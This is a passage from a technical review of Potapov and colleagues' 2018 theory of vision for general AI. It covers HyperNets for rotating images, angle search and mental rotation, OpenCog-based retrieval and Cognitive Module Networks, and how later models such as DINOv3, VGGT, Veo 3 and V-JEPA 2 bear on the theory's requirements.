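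An invented example shows why supplying the angle as an extra input is a poor solution. Suppose the task is to swap the pixels of a two-pixel image. To turn (5, 2) into (2, 5), the network has to add (−3, 3), but to turn (1, 4) into (4, 1), it has to add (3, −3). No fixed addition works for both images, but multiplying by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the pixels of any such image.

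In the layer where the angle enters, an ordinary network can only add to the signals. Potapov's group instead used a second-order network, in which one part sets or scales the connection weights of another. Potapov, Shcherbakov and colleagues (2018), in *HyperNets and their application to learning spatial transformations*, give the formula:

W_c = softmax(a(φ)),  z = (W_c ⊗ W) x

φ holds the parameters of the transformation, such as the sine and cosine of the angle. A control network turns them into numbers a(φ), and the softmax function makes these positive and scales them to add up to one. The symbol ⊗ means that each control weight in W_c multiplies the corresponding ordinary weight in W. The resulting matrix acts on the image x to give the output z. In the two-pixel case, if every entry of W is 1 and we ignore the softmax scaling, the control network swaps the pixels by opening the two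 crossing connections and closing the two straight ones. It does the reverse to leave the image unchanged.

The network can also rotate symbols it has never seen. For a given angle, the simple version applies one matrix to every image, so it learns where ink at each pixel should go, whatever the ink depicts. From upside-down 0s and 7s, it learns where to put the strokes of an upside-down 4. The second-order network in the AGI paper rotated a new symbol to arbitrary angles and had trouble only in the corners of the image. The corners had always been black in training, so the network could not learn where their contents should go. The method works because it has a built-in assumption that rotation does not depend on content, which the recognition networks lacked. Potapov and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture is rather specialized.

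The HyperNets paper has further tests. Networks trained only on digits could also rotate letters. When training used only multiples of 45 degrees, the simple network produced visible flaws at the angles in between, while a deeper one with convolutional layers handled them. The researchers also tried affine transformations, which combine shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting, and reported these average errors in the rebuilt images:

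| Network | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| Simple HyperNet | 0.0494 |
| Deep HyperNet | 0.0138 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0606 |

The deep HyperNet's loss was less than a quarter of the autoencoder's. The simple HyperNet's advantage was smaller but is more informative, because that model had only one layer of controlled weights and still beat a deeper convolutional network.

In a last experiment, the deep HyperNet had to turn digits upright without being given the angle. Potapov and colleagues fed the rotated image to both the main network and the control network, and the outputs were mostly good. They report that the network "somehow" handled even 6 and 9 correctly. An image that looks like an upright 9 could be an upside-down 6, and only small habits of handwriting could distinguish the two. The paper prints too few examples to show how reliably the network told them apart.

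The evidence is thin. It consists mostly of pictures, with some loss curves and one small table, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. The images are tiny, and the method in its simplest form would not scale. Connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to every other requires 614,656 weights, and a one-megapixel photograph would require a trillion. Training also required pairs of images, and the drawing experiments required the exact parameters of each transformation. A robot might get such parameters from its own movements, but not for everything that moves in front of it.

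David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had already used the name "hypernetworks" in 2016 for networks that generate the weights of other networks, and the HyperNets paper does not cite them. Later theory supports the general idea. Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, point out that supplying a condition as an extra input amounts to changing only the biases, or constant terms, of a network's first layer. Deeper layers can use this to respond to the condition more flexibly, but that requires more parameters. For a main input of m₁ numbers, a condition of m₂ numbers and a permitted error ε, Galanti and Wolf proved under certain assumptions that the main network needs on the order of ε^−(m₁+m₂) parameters, but only about ε^−m₁ with a hypernetwork. If both inputs have two numbers and the error is 0.1, that is 10,000 parameters against 100, ignoring constant factors and the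 size of the network that processes the condition.

Galanti and Wolf also trained networks to identify the angle between an image and its rotated copy, in steps of 30 degrees. Hypernetworks made far fewer errors than networks that took the condition as an extra input, on both digits and small colour photographs. Their theorems prove that a small main network can suffice, but not that training will find it.

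### Searching over angles

Potapov and colleagues proposed another remedy that leaves the recognition network unchanged. If the generative model can rotate any scene, the system can treat the angle as an unknown and search for it. Given an upside-down 3, it would rotate the image by a trial angle and pass it to the recognizer. The generative model would then try to redraw the rotated image from the recognizer's description, and the original from the same description with the angle changed back. At the right angle, both attempts succeed. Potapov and colleagues compare this to mental rotation, which they say people use to recognize objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. In Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's classic experiments, the time people took to compare two objects grew in proportion to the angle between them, as it would if they were turning one of the objects in their minds.

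The 2018 paper did not test this idea. Such a search would have some difficulty with a 6, because two angles give a consistent answer and only prior knowledge can decide between them. The number of combinations to try also rises quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values each for the angle, the size and two directions of shift make 10,000 combinations. Potapov and colleagues therefore suggest using such searches only occasionally, when ordinary recognition fails.

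Dinh and Deny have since tested a method closely related to the proposal. Their network converts an image into 70 numbers and learns a matrix that acts on these numbers as a rotation of 36 degrees. Applying the matrix repeatedly gives larger rotations, including ones that never occurred in training. During training, the program is given each image's angle, uses the matrix to undo the rotation, and adjusts the network so that two views of the same digit then have nearly the same numbers. For a new image, it tries every possible rotation and keeps the one whose result is closest to 2,000 stored examples.

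At angles outside the training range, this method recognized 86 to 87 per cent of digits, compared with 25 to 32 per cent for the ordinary network. When Dinh and Deny supplied the correct angle, the figure rose to 95 or 96 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from the search. The method rotates and compares codes without ever drawing an image, which shows that mental rotation in a machine does not require a model that generates pixels. Dinh and Deny tested only simple digits on chequered backgrounds, and they note that nobody has yet shown that methods of this kind work on large, complex data sets at unfamiliar angles.

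A search needs some sign that it has reached the right angle. Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, seem to recognise some orientations much better than others. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *RotBench* by asking whether a photograph was upright, upside down or rotated a quarter turn in either direction. GPT-4o was right on 99 per cent of upright images and 93 per cent of upside-down ones, but on only 69 per cent for one quarter turn and 19 per cent for the other. None of the models, which included GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reliably told the quarter turns apart. Human accuracy averaged above 97 per cent for every orientation. Extra training on rotated images did not solve the problem, because gains on one quarter turn came with losses on the other.

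Niu and colleagues then rotated each photograph by further known amounts, asked the model for the orientation of each copy, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took a majority vote. This improved the weaker models considerably. The method searches over angles from outside the model, and it requires several queries per image and a fixed list of possible angles. The test measures whether a model can name an orientation, which is a different ability from recognizing a rotated object, and newer models may do better.

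Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested more directly whether models can rotate an image internally. They showed nine small open models a picture of a short string and asked how it would read upside down ("68", for example, becomes "89"). Six of the models read over 93 per cent of the strings correctly in both the original and the rotated versions. But when they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated reading, the best model was right 6.14 per cent of the time. Instructions to work step by step did not reliably help. In the one model they examined internally, the activity came close to the pattern for reading the rotated string, but the answer still drifted back towards the original. When the strings were typed instead of shown as images, the models that accept plain text also did much worse at predicting the rotated string than at reading it,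 so at least part of the difficulty lies in working out the transformation.

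## What working vision systems show

Under the 2018 theory, an AGI needs a vision system that works closely with memory and reasoning. Potapov's group tried to build this connection on OpenCog, an open-source cognitive architecture that stores knowledge as a graph and draws conclusions by applying rules to it.

OpenCog (2017) had already started a research initiative on vision in September 2017, based on a design called SynerGAN. SynerGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN, an earlier variant, gives the generator a few extra inputs and trains it so that another network can recover them from the image. With handwritten digits, one input may come to control which digit appears and another its slant. SynerGAN would replace these inputs with a symbolic system that reasons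 with probabilities and searches for recurring patterns. For a complex scene, several SynerGANs would process different parts of the image, and some would process the output of others.

This is close to what Potapov and colleagues call for in their 2018 paper, since the latent description would be in a form that a reasoning system can use. But the project's public repository received its last code on 31 October 2017, two months after it opened. The plan lists milestones from trials of existing GANs to combinations of SynerGANs but gives no results for any of them. Potapov's group later described systems that used recognition networks instead.

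### Finding a person inside a car

Potapov, Zhdanov and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures*, described a program that searches video for frames with particular content. The group thought a single neural network for the whole task would be hard to train and less flexible than a system with explicit knowledge, so they used a network only to detect objects and used OpenCog to process the queries.

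Potapov and colleagues compared two ready-made detectors, YOLOv2 and Deformable R-FCN, both trained on the same 80 object categories. R-FCN first proposes regions that may contain something and then examines each one, while YOLOv2 processes the whole image in one pass. R-FCN misclassified fewer objects, but it also found fewer and often drew several boxes around the same one. YOLOv2 found more of the things someone might search for, such as furniture and clothing, so the group chose it. They judged the detectors by watching their output side by side and report no measurements.

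A query for "a person inside a car" works as follows (the coordinates are invented):

1. YOLOv2 finds a car between pixels 100 and 500 across the frame and between 100 and 300 down it. It finds a person between 220 and 300 across and between 140 and 230 down.
2. The program adds a node to OpenCog's graph for each box, with links to its label, its coordinates and its frame.
3. The query is a piece of graph with blanks: some frame contains a box labelled "person" and a box labelled "car", and the first is inside the second. The graph does not yet contain the fact about "inside", so the reasoning engine looks for a rule that can supply it.
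4. The rule compares the coordinates. The person's box lies within the car's box on all four sides, so the engine adds the missing fact. The query now matches, and the program returns the frame.

Once someone defines a spatial relation, it works for all 6,320 ordered pairs of different objects that eighty categories make. This is an advantage of explicit rules, because nobody had to train a network on pictures of people in cars. The group had not yet added queries about more than two objects.

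The weakness is that "inside" refers to rectangles on a flat picture. A pedestrian who walks in front of a parked car also has a box within the car's box, so the program can't distinguish the pedestrian from a driver. The only spatial rule the group printed in full has a related problem. It counts one box as to the right of another if its left edge is further right, so the person in the example is also "to the right of" the car. This may be a misprint, since a variable name suggests that the rule should have used the second box's right edge. The pedestrian problem is more serious because telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of depth, which is why the 2018 theory requires a three-dimensional description of the scene.

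In one example from Potapov and colleagues, a recognition error made the program return the wrong frame for "a person with a backpack". In another frame, the box for a vase lay inside the box for the flowers in it, so a normal query would miss it. They also used deliberately odd queries to find frames where the detector had drawn its boxes wrongly. They give examples of success and failure but no accuracy figure, so the paper is evidence that such queries can work, but not of how often they do.

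Potapov and colleagues acknowledge that they joined the two parts of their retrieval system only loosely, and argue that "even a loose integration provides practical benefits". In their theory paper of the same year, they criticized other cognitive architectures for this kind of loose connection. The retrieval system's detector finishes before the reasoning starts, and a query can't make it process the image again. Labels are also all or nothing, although OpenCog can handle probabilities, so an uncertain detection of a backpack counts as much as a certain one. They planned a program that would learn which arrangements of bounding boxes are usual and use them to spot probable detection errors. This would have let expectations influence perception, as their theory requires.

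### Networks inside the chain of reasoning

A year later, the group connected the two parts more closely. In *Cognitive Module Networks for Grounded Reasoning* (2019), Potapov, Belikov and colleagues start from questions that a system can't answer from a list of labels, such as whether two chairs are similar or whether several people are looking in the same direction. The system has to go back to the visual features.

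Their solution was to attach neural networks to the symbols. The symbol "zebra" has a network that takes the features of a box and returns the probability that the box shows a zebra. To answer "Is the zebra fat?", OpenCog goes through the boxes, runs the "zebra" and "fat" networks on each, and combines the results. It runs only the networks needed for the question. To answer what colour a car is, it gets the list of colours to test from the knowledge base. Each concept gets its own yes-or-no decision because concepts can overlap. A boy is also a child, and an object can be both black and white.

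The networks can also learn from the conclusions that OpenCog reaches. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.6 that an object is an apple, and the knowledge base holds that 90 per cent of apples and 20 per cent of other objects are green (the numbers are invented). OpenCog's rule for such an inference gives

P(green) = P(green | apple) · P(apple) + P(green | not apple) · P(not apple) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62

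If the object is green, the result should have been higher. Raising P(apple) by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.07, and training uses this relation to pass the error back through the rule to the network's weights. The network then learns something about apples from an answer about colour, without a label for the apple. The signal is weak, though, because training on a green pear would also push P(apple) up.

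Potapov, Belikov and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks*, tested the backward step alone, without images. They gave the program fruits of known type and colour, and it learned how likely each type was to have each colour. The learned value settled at the observed share, so if 30 of 40 apples are green, it is 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that simple counting gives the same answer. Passing errors back is meant for long chains of rules, where working out the best values by hand would be tedious.

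Potapov and colleagues also note that if the program learns both the probabilities and the formula that combines them, it can reach correct conclusions with meaningless probabilities, because the formula compensates for the distortion. The same problem can arise in vision when a recognizer and a generator change their codes together. They suggest training on more varied examples, some with known probabilities, but would prefer a method that guarantees the probabilities keep their meaning.

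The fullest demonstration in *Cognitive Module Networks* is an OpenCog version of Transparency by Design, an existing model that answers questions about the CLEVR collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solids. To answer "What color is the cylinder?", the original runs a fixed sequence: one network marks where the cylinder is, another extracts colour information from that region, and a classifier names the colour. The OpenCog version treats the colour as an unknown. Its engine tries the network for each colour in its knowledge base to find one that still marks something when combined with the network for cylinders.

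Because the question is now a condition to satisfy, the system can use general knowledge to change the order of the steps. Given the question "To the left of what object is the green pyramid?", it can find the pyramid first and then look to its right, as most people probably would, if its knowledge base includes the fact that left and right are opposites. Each network must then work with output from networks that it may not have followed in training, and the group did not test whether the networks can do this.

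The original model answered 99.1 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly. Potapov, Belikov and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their version, so it is unknown whether its more general reasoning engine lowers accuracy, or by how much. NS-VQA, a rival system, separates vision from reasoning completely. It turns the picture into a table of objects and the question into a program that runs on the table. *CLOSURE* (2019), a study of how well models trained on CLEVR generalize, reports that NS-VQA is 99.8 per cent accurate on CLEVR.

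*Cognitive Module Networks* calls this separation an oversimplification that will not scale to the real world. The objection has some merit, because while a few words about shape, size, colour, material and position describe a CLEVR object almost completely, a short list of labels is not enough to decide whether two real chairs are similar. But the separated design did slightly better on the benchmark the group chose for its demonstration, and the group offered no comparison on photographs. The case for tight coupling therefore rests on such examples rather than on measurement.

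The 2019 system corrects part of the fault in the retrieval system, because the reasoning engine selects which networks to run and errors in its conclusions can be used to retrain them. But it has no generative model to check a description against the image, and no memory of a scene that lasts from one image to the next.

### Later models and the 2018 requirements

Much larger models have since met some of the paper's requirements separately. The clearest case of learning without labels is DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025 and trained on about 1.7 billion images. One copy of the network receives small crops of an image and learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that receives larger crops. Meta's researchers then froze the network and trained a single linear layer on top of it to classify every pixel in the everyday scenes of ADE20K, a standard test that scores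 the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100. DINOv3 scored 55.9, compared with 49.5 for its predecessor.

DINOv3 cannot generate images, so it is strong evidence against the 2018 claim about labels. The last layer needed labels, but only to attach human names to regions.

Current vision systems partly meet the requirement to recover three-dimensional structure. VGGT, a 2025 model from Oxford University and Meta, takes one to several hundred photographs and estimates the camera positions, the depth of each pixel and the position of points in space in one pass. In a test on video clips of houses, it scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera positions and took about 0.2 seconds. When the researchers refined its estimates with a conventional geometric search, which adjusts cameras and points until they agree with the images, the score rose to 93.5 and the time to 1.8 seconds.

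This is good evidence for dividing the work between fast recognition and slower search, as Potapov and colleagues proposed. However, VGGT learned from scenes whose geometry was already known. It also does not divide the scene into objects or estimate surface reflectivity and light sources, all of which Potapov and colleagues wanted in the description they proposed in 2018.

Experiments now inform the dispute over generating pixels. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of Veo 3, a video generator, on visual tasks it had not been specifically trained for. They gave it an image and an instruction and read the answer from the video it produced. With ten attempts at each, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of small mazes, compared with 14 per cent for the previous version. At tracing the edges of objects it scored 0.77, below the 0.90 of the best specialized method. A network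 that learns to generate video evidently also learns a good deal about scenes, which supports Potapov and colleagues' view that generation helps perception.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, is evidence that a vision system doesn't need to predict pixels. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting the features that another network computes for hidden parts of each clip. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could predict how the features would change when a robot arm moved. The system then selected the arm's movements by comparing these predictions with a picture of the goal. In the 2018 paper's terms, V-JEPA 2 is an environment model μ that works on latent states without generating images of its predictions.

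The developers compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to the same robot. With V-JEPA 2, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and planning took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, planning took four minutes per action and the arm never completed the task. The trials were few, and Cosmos considered fewer possible actions because it was so slow, so the result is better evidence about computing time than about which model represents the scene better. V-JEPA 2 was also sensitive to the position of the camera, which suggests that its latent states still depended on viewpoint. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine must generate images down to the pixel to act on what it sees, although planning of this kind does seem to require prediction.

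None of these four models is the kind of system Potapov's group wanted, in which perception, memory and reasoning constantly correct one another. Multimodal language models come closer in one respect, because image features enter the same network that does the reasoning. Since the release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, some have also been able to crop, enlarge or rotate an image partway through an answer, so they can re-examine it, which the retrieval system could not do. But o3 was among the models that confused quarter turns in Niu and colleagues' tests, so closely connecting vision to reasoning does not guarantee good spatial perception.

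The requirement with the least evidence is that a machine should keep learning without damaging what it has already learned. DINOv3, VGGT, Veo 3 and V-JEPA 2 all had fixed weights in the tests described here, so the results don't show whether such a model could adapt its lower levels to its first snowfall and still interpret the descriptions it stored in summer.
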